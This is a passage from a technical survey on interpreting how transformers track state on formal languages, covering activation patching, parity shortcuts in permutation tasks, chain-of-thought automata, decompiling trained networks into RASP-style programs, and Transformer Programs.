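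In the composing transformer, only some later positions follow the donor after the swap. After layer 1, each position holds the function for its last two symbols, so the swap changes "flip" to "keep" at position 2. Position 4 combines that function with its own, so it follows the donor. Position 3 combines its own function with the one at position 1, so the swap doesn't affect it. In a longer string, only the even-numbered positions after position 2 would follow the donor.

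A failed swap shows that later answers don't depend on the replaced vector. The network may still represent the state, since all three networks compute Parity correctly. A successful swap at position 2 shows little, because the output layer reads that vector. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a swap of this kind in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Replacing the vector at the answering position, one block before the end, recovered 97.5 per cent of the gap between the original and corrupted outputs on Parity, even though the other positions kept their corrupted vectors. The replaced vector is therefore nearly sufficient for that answer, but the test doesn't show whether answers at later positions would change.

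Some transformers may have no running state to swap. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) constructs a four-layer network for Parity that needs attention only at the last position. The earlier positions supply only their own symbols and position encodings, so none of their vectors contains the parity of a prefix.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found the bypass in trained transformers. Their networks received 1 to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of response symbols. In a two-layer transformer, the second layer's output can't reach later positions, so a running count would have to pass through the first layer's output. The researchers replaced that whole vector with one from another sequence, and the network's behaviour didn't change in 96.4 per cent of trials. The figure was 94.9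 per cent when filler symbols prevented the network from inferring the count from the position.

The same researchers could swap a count in recurrent networks, but in the transformers trained with filler symbols they had to change how much a single input symbol added to the count. This had the intended effect in 93.5 per cent of trials. These transformers apparently recount the earlier symbols at every step.

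However, such searches can be so flexible that a successful swap doesn't identify the algorithm. To find a count, Grant and colleagues trained a rotation of the hidden vectors so that swapping some of the rotated coordinates would have the desired effect. When they allowed more general linear maps, swaps in one set of recurrent networks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time for two different programs, one that counts up and then down and one that keeps two separate counts.

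### Changing many positions at once

Swapping several vectors can reveal what a transformer uses instead of a running state. Zhang and Li trained transformers to track the orientation of a square as each symbol in a string gives it a quarter-turn or reflects it. With only these two symbols, a network can find the orientation by counting, because the orientation depends on the string's length and on the parity of two counts, the number of quarter-turns at odd positions and the number at even positions.

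The researchers chose a donor string that differed from the recipient at one odd position and one even position. Before the last layer, they replaced the recipient's vectors at all odd positions of the prefix with the donor's. If each vector contained the orientation so far, the vectors at odd positions after both changes would reflect both. Instead, the output moved only towards the answer for a string with the odd-position change alone, as expected if the network gathers separate counts from the whole prefix.

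The switch was incomplete until the researchers also replaced the vector at the answering position, which already contained some of the counts. The output then switched 76 to 100 per cent of the time across eight models. In a follow-up, the researchers tested two new networks against 18 criteria fixed in advance. One network met all 18 and the other met 14.

Replacing the vectors at every position of the prefix in one layer also avoids the bypass. At the input, this exchanges one prefix for another, so any correct network would pass the test. In higher layers, it shows how far information about the early symbols has travelled.

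*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) used this method on transformers that read a sequence of permutations and predict the arrangement after each one. Each sequence had 100 permutations of either three or five objects, so the automaton has either 6 or 120 states. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model, fine-tuned on the task.

For each test, they made a corrupted copy of a sequence by changing only the first permutation. They ran the network on the corrupted copy, restored the original vectors from position 1 to position t in one layer, and looked at the final answer. Let D be the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The score is

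$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if restoring the vectors has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

Different algorithms should give different patterns, or signatures. For a sequence of eight permutations, the table shows how much of the prefix must be restored at the input and after each layer. The last column shows what a linear probe should find.

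| Algorithm | Positions to restore | What the probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | the state at one more position per layer |
| Whole sequence in a fixed number of layers | 1 at first, then all 8 | the state at every position after those layers |
| Composition in a tree | 1, 2, 4, 8 | the state at twice as many positions per layer |
| Parity first, then composition | 1, 2, 4, 8 if both answers have the same parity; otherwise all 8 once parity is known | parity everywhere in an early layer; the state as for composition |

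The doubling in the third row comes from how composition collects segments. After layer 1, the last position still needs the function stored at position 2, which includes the first permutation. After layer 2, it needs the function at position 4. After layer 3, its own vector contains everything it needs, so restoring the earlier vectors has no effect.

The *parity* of a permutation is whether producing it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. The parity of the result depends only on how many permutations in the sequence are odd, so a network can find it by counting. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three. The network then determines which of the three is correct by combining segments.

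### Two mechanisms in trained networks

The networks that Li and colleagues studied showed either the composition signature or the parity-first signature. Patching and probing always agreed on which one a network had. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step computation. They also found no network that used a fixed number of layers for the whole task, although such a solution exists for three objects.

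In parity-first networks, a probe could read the parity from early layers. When a partial prefix of activations was restored after those layers, the answers had the wrong parity but kept some other information about the original arrangement. In composition networks, parity was linearly readable either only in the final layer or not at all.

The attention patterns also differed. Each head's score was the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90.1 per cent in a parity-first network and 3.3 per cent in a composition network.

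Zhang and Li give a reason why parity is such a natural shortcut. For sequences of at least three permutations, they prove that parity is the only information about the result that a network can always recover without using the order of the permutations. (Their theorem covers all groups, and this is what it implies when every permutation of the objects is allowed.)

These experiments provide causal evidence for tree-like composition, which Merrill and Sabharwal's measurements of depth could not. But Li and colleagues note that finding an algorithm's signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses that algorithm. Changing the first permutation shows where its influence goes, but a different computation could route that influence in the same way.

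Model size had little effect on which mechanism a network learned. GPT-2 models were split roughly evenly between composition and the parity-first mechanism, whether or not they had previously trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn composition if they had trained on text and the parity-first mechanism if they had not. The order of the training examples could also change which mechanism a network learned.

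The researchers could also influence which mechanism a network learned. Networks trained to predict parity before the main task learned the parity-first mechanism. Training a new network to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where some permutations tended to occur together, always led to composition. Predicting random symbols had no such effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. Gradually increasing the sequence length didn't determine the mechanism either, since two of five runs learned composition and three learned parity first.

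Both kinds of network stayed accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. Composition networks generally stayed accurate at longer lengths, and their accuracy on parity and on the full state fell below 98 per cent at the same length. Parity-first networks still predicted parity correctly at lengths where they had begun to get the arrangement wrong.

A network can also learn the parity step but almost none of the composition. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer on permutations of four objects for five million updates. It tracked the exact arrangement reliably for only the first nine positions. From position 17 to 100, it predicted the parity correctly 99.67 per cent of the time. When the parity was correct, it chose the correct arrangement only 8.28 per cent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing at random among the 12 arrangements with that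 parity. Its small depth may be part of the reason, since four layers of pairwise composition cover only 16 symbols.

An automaton extracted from this network's answers to short sequences could have all 24 states, while one extracted from its answers to long sequences would distinguish little more than odd and even permutations. On A5, counting odd permutations gives no information because all the permutations are even. Zhang and Li's four-layer transformers were at chance on A5 from position 17 onwards.

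### Recurrence through written states

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, changes the problem because the model reads its own output back as input. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, the prompt lists group elements $m_1,\ldots,m_n$, and the transformer then writes the states $q_1,\ldots,q_n$ one at a time. The correct next state is

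$$q_i=\delta(q_{i-1},m_i).$$

The previous state $q_{i-1}$ is now an input symbol, so it is available from the lowest layer. The network needs to compute only one transition before it writes the next state and starts again at the lowest layer. Because of this recurrence through the output, the number of layers no longer limits how many transitions the network can compute in sequence.

The paper tests three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, A5, and a combination of A4 with addition modulo five. One-layer transformers learned all three on sequences of up to 100 elements with chain of thought, but couldn't learn the longer sequences in A5 without it.

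To find the components responsible, the researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on sequences of two to 20 elements. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a prompt that led to a different next state. The first MLP mattered at the position of $m_i$, where it helps encode the input symbol. Attention heads carry that information to the latest written state, and the MLPs in the last few layers mainly carry out the transition. On average, the final MLP contributed 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's logit (its score before softmax).

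There are 3,600 combinations of previous state and input symbol, and 60 of them lead to each next state. The researchers took the 60 combinations that ranked highest for each neuron and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They could assign 90.0 per cent of neurons in the last MLP to a state, 79.6 per cent in the second-to-last and 38.7 per cent in the third-to-last. About 15.5 per cent of neurons in the last MLP matched a state's 60 combinations perfectly.

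These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. An overlap of 12 combinations out of 60 was enough to assign a neuron to a state, although a random set would share only one combination on average. The published procedure also multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct next state. If the ranking uses this product, a neuron equally active on every combination could match one state's set perfectly.

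The paper bases its compression and distinction scores on how many active neurons two prompts share. The scores averaged 0.991 on A5 and exceeded 0.99 on the other two groups.

Similar text can't fully explain the high compression, because 60 different combinations of previous state and input lead to the same next state. But neurons in the last MLP could be grouped by the output symbol they help to produce, and this task doesn't separate the symbol from the state because each state has its own symbol. The neurons active for a state can also vary from one written step to another.

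### What happens when a written state is wrong

The researchers also patched at the level of symbols by changing the written states. Errors in states before $q_{i-1}$ hardly affected the next prediction, but an error in $q_{i-1}$ reduced accuracy to 0.017, about the same as guessing among 60 states. The network therefore relies mainly on the latest written state.

This accuracy figure doesn't show whether the network applied the correct transition to the wrong state. A network that did so would never give the original answer, because in a group, the same symbol always takes two different states to two different next states. A stronger test would measure how often the network outputs the state that follows from the wrong state.

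Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896, but it also brought back the bypass. The vector at the position of $q_{i-2}$ contains the network's own prediction of $q_{i-1}$, and the last layer can attend to that vector instead of the incorrect symbol. When the researchers blocked attention to that position, a probe's accuracy in finding the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero.

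Networks could also learn to skip writing out some steps. When the training data left out some intermediate states, a probe at the latest position could find the next three states. Suppressing the first made the second almost unreadable, which suggests that the network computed them in order in successive layers. A few transitions can therefore happen in one pass, but each needs more layers.

Even when every state was written down, the networks didn't generalise far beyond their training lengths. After training on up to 20 elements, a version without position encodings scored 0.99 at length 20, 0.53 at length 23 and zero at length 30. An LSTM scored 1.00 throughout. The transformer still has to find the right input symbol for each step, even though the transition doesn't become harder as the sequence grows.

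### An ordinary transition function

For the network trained without errors, a researcher can extract a transition function directly by giving the network each of the 3,600 combinations of written state and next input symbol and tabulating the states it writes. Repeating each query with different earlier symbols and states would show whether the result depends only on the current combination. If it does, the table is an ordinary transition function, and following it reproduces what the network writes.

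This works because the researchers supplied the list of states and trained the network to write them. Liu and colleagues found that a network can write states without using them.

A model that answers in one pass has no such written state. The transformers that Li and colleagues studied also output a state after every permutation, but those outputs were never fed back as input. Later positions computed their states from the original permutations and the vectors derived from them, which is why their activations showed composition over increasingly long segments. A transition table extracted from a model that writes its states doesn't show that the same model would follow those transitions internally if it answered in one pass.

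## Translating a trained transformer into a short program

A transition table suits a network that outputs its states one at a time. A short program whose steps resemble attention heads and MLPs would be a closer match for a transformer that answers in one pass.

### Programs without a running state

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP, a programming language of this kind, in 2021. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the string, and a program builds new variables from old ones with three operations. *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. *Aggregate* averages a variable over the marked positions. A *position-wise map* applies the same function at each position separately. In a transformer, these correspond to the comparison of queries and keys, the weighted average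 of values, and the MLP.

The following program uses the lookup method described earlier to find the state of $(01)^*$ after every non-empty prefix:

```
previous = aggregate(select position i-1, symbol)
error    = map: 1 if symbol = previous, or if i = 1 and symbol = 1; otherwise 0
errors   = aggregate(select positions 1 to i, error)
state    = map: dead if errors > 0; otherwise "after a 0" if symbol = 0,
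                and start if symbol = 1
```

On 0010, the only error is at position 2, so the values of "errors" are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The state is "after a 0" at position 1 and "dead" at positions 2 to 4.

The program has four lines, however long the string is. No line uses the state at the previous position, so each line can run at all positions at once, as a transformer layer does.

C-RASP, the counting language that helps predict length generalisation, belongs to the same family. But a short C-RASP program for a formal language shows only that a simple solution exists, and a trained network may use a different one.

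### From programs to weights, and back

Researchers could turn programs into transformers before they could do the reverse. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. It can also produce the transformers with known programs that are needed to train a decompiler. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that building a network from a written description is much easier than describing an existing network.

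Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs into transformers and trained another transformer, the decompiler, to recover each program from the compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26 per cent exactly, and 73 per cent of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. However, compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while trained weights are dense and have no obvious structure. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated.

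Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained modified transformers that are easy to convert into programs. They left open whether a short program could be recovered from a transformer trained in the usual way.

### Rewriting the network exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite all of a network's computations as a program, then look for a shorter one. Their language, D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), uses softmax attention, so it can reproduce a real attention head exactly.

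A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At position i, *token* is a list $t_i$ with a 1 for the current symbol and 0 for every other symbol, and *pos* is a similar list $p_i$ for the position number. The vector that enters the first layer is $Et_i+Pp_i$, where the matrices E and P contain the network's vectors for symbols and positions. The attention score between positions i and j is then

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j+Pp_j),$$

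where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is $t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j$. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per symbol, so it shows directly how strongly each symbol attends to each other symbol. The other terms do the same for pairs of positions and for pairs of one symbol and one position. In D-RASP, each term is a separate select.

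The head's output separates in the same way, into a part that depends on how much attention went to each symbol and a part that depends on how much went to each position. Each part becomes a new variable whose entries still refer to symbols or positions instead of the network's 256 or so unlabelled dimensions. Higher layers have one variable for each path through the network, such as "symbols, through head 2 of layer 1, then head 4 of layer 3". MLPs become position-wise maps, and a final operation called *project* converts each variable into scores for the possible outputs.

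This rewriting works only if layer normalisation is linear. Normally it isn't, because it subtracts the mean from a vector and then divides by the standard deviation, which depends on all the paths together. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a trained constant. If this changes the network's behaviour too much, the method fails at the first step.

The exact program is usually enormous. With four heads, each variable can skip attention or pass through any of the heads, which multiplies the number of variables by five. If the researchers also split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, the number doubles. Starting from two variables, four layers then give 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 variables. The number of selects grows even faster because each select pairs two variables. Each head in the fourth layer pairs 2,000 variables with 2,000 others,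 which takes four million lines. The complete program for a network with four layers and four heads has 16,201,616 lines.

### Cutting the program down

Next, the method removes the parts of the network that make little difference to the output. It trains a gate for each connection. A closed gate replaces the vector passing through the connection with a constant, so the connection carries no information about the string. Training penalises the number of open gates and any difference between the pruned network's predictions and the original's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then the paths that remain, and finally the pairings of queries and keys.

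A stronger penalty on open gates gives a shorter but less accurate program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues try many penalties and keep the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of sampled strings. The program agrees on a string only if its predictions match the network's at every position that counted in training.

They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library they wrote. For example, a select might become "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the same symbol", and an MLP might become "keep only the largest entry". If no library operation fits a matrix, they simplify the matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, they leave the MLP in the program and interpret it from sample inputs and outputs. In the published programs, library operations replaced 34 per cent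 of selects, 30 per cent of projects and only 19 per cent of MLPs.

### Which networks the method could translate

The experiments used 17 of the regular languages from the 2020 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues. The networks had one, two or four layers and were trained on valid strings of up to 50 symbols to predict which symbols could come next. For each language, the researchers kept the network that did best on longer strings. The table gives the percentage of strings of 101 to 150 symbols that this network got right, with some letters changed to match the notation used here.

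| Language | Correct strings | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100 | a fixed answer |
| $(10)^*$ | 100 | uses the latest symbol |
| $aa^*bb^*cc^*dd^*ee^*$ | 100 | uses the latest symbol |
| $\{a,b\}^*d\{b,c\}^*$ | 100 | checks whether a d has occurred |
| $0^*1^*0^*1^*$ | 100 | looks for earlier runs of 0s and 1s |
| $(00)^*$ | 100 | compares two position numbers |
| D2 | 100 | compares weighted bracket counts |
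| D4 | 98.3 | compares bracket counts |
| D12 | 97.4 | compares bracket counts, with corrections |
| No 000 anywhere | 100 | failed |
| D3 | 100 | failed |
| $(0000)^*$ | 100 | failed |
| $(0101)^*$ | 100 | failed |
| $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ | 100 | failed |
| No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 88.3 | failed |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | 21.6 | failed |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 2.3 | failed |

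Fourteen networks generalised, meaning they scored at least 90 per cent on the longest strings. The method translated nine of them and none of the three networks that did not generalise.

Some of the programs confirm rules previously inferred from outputs alone. At the start and after a 0, the program for $(10)^*$ allows a 1 or the end of the string, and after a 1 it allows only a 0. This is the two-state rule without a dead state that Adriaensen and Maene extracted for $(01)^*$, with the symbols exchanged. The program for $(00)^*$ decides whether the string may end without counting the 0s. It retrieves the position number of the start symbol, and an MLP combines it with the current position number. It needs to retrieve the start position because random offsets during training made strings begin at different positions.

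All eight failures occurred when the researchers tried to make layer normalisation linear. One of the five networks that generalised but couldn't be translated had learned $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$, a language that has no C-RASP program and on which transformers in other studies didn't generalise. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy because it didn't include strings designed to be especially hard. They see the failed translation as consistent with the theory.

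That explanation doesn't work for D3. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the C-RASP program for D4 gives a program for D3, and the D3 network scored 100 per cent at every length tested. The network may well compare bracket counts as the D4 network does, but rely on layer normalisation to rescale them. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the D3 network lacks a simple algorithm. But layer normalisation may not be the only obstacle. When the researchers left it unchanged and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections.

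The researchers also trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying. Some networks generalised on eight of these tasks, and the method translated at least one of those networks for each task. No network generalised on the other three, which were Parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols, and the method translated none of the networks for them. The Parity network was right on 93.9 per cent of strings of up to 50 symbols but 63.2 per cent of strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

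The largest reduction was on a task of finding the most frequent letter in a string. The 16,201,616-line program for a four-layer network shrank to three lines that average the symbols so far, use the frequencies as scores, and apply softmax. The 56-line program for a one-layer network shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

### Does generalising make a network translatable?

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) summarises the pattern by saying that models that don't generalise to longer strings can't be decompiled. The researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed, and the results include exceptions. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised, yet the method translated two. On a task that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised, but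 the method translated only seven.

The test strings also explain part of the pattern. A program has to agree with the network on strings of up to 150 symbols, including lengths where a network that hasn't generalised may give erratic answers. Six networks were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest test strings. When the researchers required agreement only up to 50 symbols, three of the six could be translated.

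The other three didn't. The method found no simple program for these networks even where they were right, so erratic behaviour on long strings wasn't the only obstacle.

### The program for D4

The most useful program for comparison with an automaton is the one for D4. The project page, *Decompiling Transformers*, writes this language as a regular expression with four nested stars, which is $(0(0(0(01)^*1)^*1)^*1)^*$ with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one. The program extracted from a one-layer network contains no nesting:

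```
1. frequencies = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
2. scores      = MLP(frequencies)
3. logits      = scores, unchanged
4. prediction  = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 gives the share of 0s, the share of 1s and the share of start symbols among the positions so far. The MLP in line 2 turns these three numbers into a score for each possible next symbol, and a positive score means that the symbol is allowed. No library operation fitted this MLP. From sample inputs, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues concluded that it follows three rules:

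- A 0 may come next if the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is less than four times the number of start symbols.
- A 1 may come next if there are more 0s than 1s.
- The string may end if there are equally many 0s and 1s.

The start symbol provides a unit of measurement. Frequencies alone don't determine counts, but the start symbol occurs exactly once, so its share after n symbols is 1/(n+1). Dividing the difference between the other two shares by this number gives the bracket depth:

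$$\frac{f_0-f_1}{f_{\text{start}}}=\#0-\#1.$$

We can now derive an automaton from the program. On a valid prefix, the depth is between zero and four. Each 0 raises it by one and each 1 lowers it by one. If the next symbol is one the program forbids, no continuation can make the string valid, so that symbol must lead to the dead state.

| State | Label (0, 1, end) | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
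| depth 0 | 101 | depth 1 | dead |
| depth 1 | 110 | depth 2 | depth 0 |
| depth 2 | 110 | depth 3 | depth 1 |
| depth 3 | 110 | depth 4 | depth 2 |
| depth 4 | 010 | dead | depth 3 |
| dead | 000 | dead | dead |

This is the six-state minimal automaton for D4 described earlier.

However, the dead state came from our knowledge of the language, not from the program. The program uses only frequencies, which are the same for 01 and 10, so it can't detect that 10 closes a bracket before opening one.

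| Prefix | Shares of 0, 1 and start | Label from the program's rules | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 101 | 000 |
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 100 | 000 |
| 00000 | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 010 | 000 |
| 000001 | 5/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 010 | 000 |

The program therefore doesn't track past violations. Someone using it to recognise D4 has to check each symbol against the previous prediction and reject the string at the first forbidden symbol. The C-RASP program given earlier detects violations itself by counting the positions where the depth was out of range, which takes a second aggregate.

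The three rules don't define a finite automaton over all possible strings. After k > 4 opening brackets, the program needs k − 3 closing brackets before it allows another 0, so each k needs its own state. The program matches the finite automaton only on valid prefixes, where the depth can't exceed four.

This may not be a complete description of the network. The researchers trained and pruned on valid strings only, so pruning would have removed any part of the network that responds only to violations. The network is very unlikely to have used the C-RASP method, because it has only one attention layer and would need a second to look for earlier errors. But the extraction doesn't show what the network would do after the prefix 10, and finding out would require running it on that prefix.

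### A margin that shrinks with length

The three rules are exact, but a network has to apply them to frequencies that get closer together as the string grows. The string may end at depth zero, where the shares of 0s and 1s are equal, but not at depth one, where they differ by 1/(n+1) after n symbols. That difference is 0.1 after nine symbols, 0.02 after 49 and about 0.0067 after 149.

This wouldn't matter with perfect arithmetic, because the share of the start symbol shrinks at the same rate, so checking whether $f_0-f_1$ is less than half of $f_{\text{start}}$ separates depth zero from depth one at any length. In a trained network, though, the weights are slightly wrong and the arithmetic has rounding errors.

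Suppose the attention head gives each opening bracket (0) one per cent more weight than each closing bracket (1), and the MLP doesn't correct for it. In a balanced string of n symbols, the n/2 opening brackets then add an extra 0.005n to the count. The error is half a bracket after 100 symbols and a whole bracket after 200, so a balanced string of 200 symbols gets the same count as an exact counter would give a string with one unclosed bracket.

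The D4 network was right on every test string of up to 100 symbols and on 98.3 per cent of those with 101 to 150. This is consistent with a shrinking margin, although it could have other causes.

The theory of D-RASP avoids this problem by assumption. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs if the D-RASP programs use no positions, always round their results down to a fixed number of binary places, and meet a condition on their matrices. Rounding down keeps a tiny negative number negative. If the programs rounded to the nearest value, a difference of −1/(n+1) would become zero on long enough strings, and a comparison based on it could fail.

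### How much 90 per cent agreement shows

An agreement threshold of 90 per cent allows the program and the network to differ on one string in ten. A mismatch at any position makes the whole string a disagreement, so the threshold is harder to meet on long strings. The final programs for the nine formal languages have agreement rates between 98 and 100 per cent.

The researchers judge whether a program meets the success threshold before they substitute library operations, so the readable version can fall below it. For one network on the interleaved majority task, agreement fell from 92 to 80 per cent after the substitutions. On a counting task, it fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

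A program can also become more accurate than the network it is meant to describe. According to the paper's appendix, the step that simplifies matrices trains them on the original task, while checking that agreement with the network stays high enough. The D12 program was right on 92 per cent of strings after pruning and, to the nearest per cent, on 100 per cent in its final form, although the network made mistakes on 2.6 per cent of the longest strings. The final program still agreed with the network on 99 per cent of strings, but anyone using it to predict the network's mistakes would miss some.

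The agreement rates come from random samples of valid strings with at most 150 symbols, so they could also miss rare failures. Adriaensen and Maene's network for $(01)^*$, for example, agreed perfectly with its extracted machine on random strings but not on long alternating ones. A D-RASP program makes it easier to guess which strings to test. For D4, long balanced strings and strings at depth four would be natural choices, because small errors in the comparison would appear there first.

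It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond these networks. The largest had four layers and vectors of width 256. All of them used a separately trained vector for each position, whereas current language models usually encode positions differently. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

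### Many weight settings, the same behaviour

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already shown, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, why transformers trained on bracket languages are hard to interpret. Researchers commonly looked for attention patterns that resemble a stack, the data structure programmers usually use to match brackets. In such a pattern, each position attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to at least 97 per cent accuracy on bounded Dyck languages and found that this pattern was not typical.

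They also prove that the task leaves the attention pattern largely undetermined. Their theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer has already identified each bracket's type and depth. Suppose we insert many copies of a matched pair, such as 01 at a suitable depth, into a prefix. The correct next symbols don't change, but each copy adds the same vector to the sum that the second layer's attention computes. If that vector isn't zero, enough copies will outweigh everything else in the sum. Layer normalisation then fixes the length of the result, so only its direction counts. So for the network to be right at every length, the contributions of the two matching brackets must cancel.

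The vectors that the two brackets contribute are fixed apart from their attention weights, so they can cancel every time only if the ratio between those weights is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Wen and colleagues call this the *balance condition*. They prove that it is necessary under a mild assumption, and sufficient if the MLP is powerful enough. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including equal attention to every position, which reveals nothing about brackets.

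In their experiments, networks with better-balanced attention tended to generalise better. Adding a training penalty for imbalance also improved accuracy on longer strings.

The D4 program is one such solution. Its attention is uniform, and matched brackets cancel when the MLP compares the two frequencies. A researcher looking only at the attention pattern would find no trace of depth. The D2 program gives the two brackets unequal weights and corrects for this later, with perfect agreement on the sampled strings. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that such an imbalance may cause errors on much longer strings.

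These programs also suggest a reply to Wen and colleagues, who criticize methods that examine one head or weight matrix at a time. D-RASP combines the matrices along each path from the input symbols to the output, and pruning tests how each connection affects the network's predictions. Uniform attention is uninformative by itself, but it is easy to interpret once we know that the next step compares the frequencies.

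Networks with different weights can also translate to the same program. For the most-frequent-letter task, ten networks trained from different random seeds had seven distinct sets of connections after pruning, but all ten translated to the same program. Results varied more for string reversal, where the nine networks that the method translated had five distinct sets of connections and gave four different programs.

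Wen and colleagues also prove that pruning a large enough random transformer can approximate any smaller transformer. A search over prunings could therefore, in principle, build a program that the trained network never used, especially when the search also trains constants and refits MLPs. This is less likely in these experiments because the networks are small. One could test for it directly by running the same search on an untrained network of the same size and checking whether an equally short program can match the trained network's answers.

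## Transformers trained to be read as discrete machines

Researchers can restrict a transformer before training so that each part has to be a rule, a lookup table or a choice from a fixed list. They then don't need to search the trained network for a program by clustering vectors or pruning connections.

The result depends on how the transformer is restricted. If every attention head and MLP must be a rule, the result is a program, which may not contain any states. If every activation must come from a fixed list of vectors, those vectors may match automaton states, but the rules that select them remain hidden in the weights.

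### Attention heads as rules

Friedman and colleagues call their restricted networks *Transformer Programs*. Each head or MLP writes its output to its own slot instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. Each slot holds one named variable, and the first variables are the symbol and its position.

A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one to copy from. Its rule pairs each possible query with exactly one key. At each position, the head finds the nearest position with the matching key and copies from there, or from the first position in the string if nothing matches. A second kind of head counts the matching positions instead. An MLP reads two variables and looks up its output in a table that covers every combination. These heads and MLPs convert exactly into Python. Only the last step uses real-valued weights instead of a rule. The network adds up the weights for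 all its variables and gives the answer with the highest total.

Two of the seven main test tasks use strings of 15 brackets. The network labels each prefix as balanced, unbalanced but still completable, or invalid, so it has to reproduce the outputs of a Moore machine with three labels. For one type of bracket, an automaton with 17 states is enough at this length: one for each depth from 0 to 15, and a dead state. For two types, an automaton that keeps the list of unclosed brackets has 65,536 states.

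Friedman and colleagues print part of a program for round and curly brackets. In the first layer, a head copies the previous bracket, and an MLP outputs category 13 if the previous and current brackets form the pair `(}` or `{)`. In the second layer, another head searches the prefix for a 13. Training found the same kind of solution as the two-layer lookup for $(01)^*$. The learned rule has an odd exception at position 3, where the second head searches for category 4 instead.

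This part of the program misses `(()}`, where the wrong closing bracket follows a matched pair, so another part must catch such errors. None of the variables is required to hold the state, and a researcher who wants the automaton still has to derive it, for example by running L\* on the Python code. The rules also list positions 0 to 15 individually and don't cover longer strings, so these programs can't show whether training found a rule that works at every length.

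### Almost right at every position

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks, including the original seven. They measured how often each label was right and how often the whole answer was right. The table gives percentages for the best networks in each study. It also gives the lengths of Friedman and colleagues' programs with redundant code removed.

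| Task | Labels right, Friedman and colleagues | Labels right, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 892 |
| Two bracket types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 733 |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| List symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 | 666 |

The bracket task is easier than it looks because about half the strings in Friedman and colleagues' data are random brackets. These strings usually become invalid within a few symbols, and every later label is then "invalid" too.

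Using a logic solver, Lee and colleagues found strings of the training length on which the bracket programs fail. On one string with two bracket types, the program correctly labelled a prefix invalid, then labelled the next, longer prefix completable. A correct automaton can't make this mistake, because no symbol leads out of the dead state. A program without a running state has to detect the earlier error again at every position, and it can detect it at one and miss it at the next.

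Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on all of Friedman and colleagues' tasks except the two that depend mainly on counting. The gap widened when the researchers doubled the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16. In the hardest setting, it was more than 50 percentage points.

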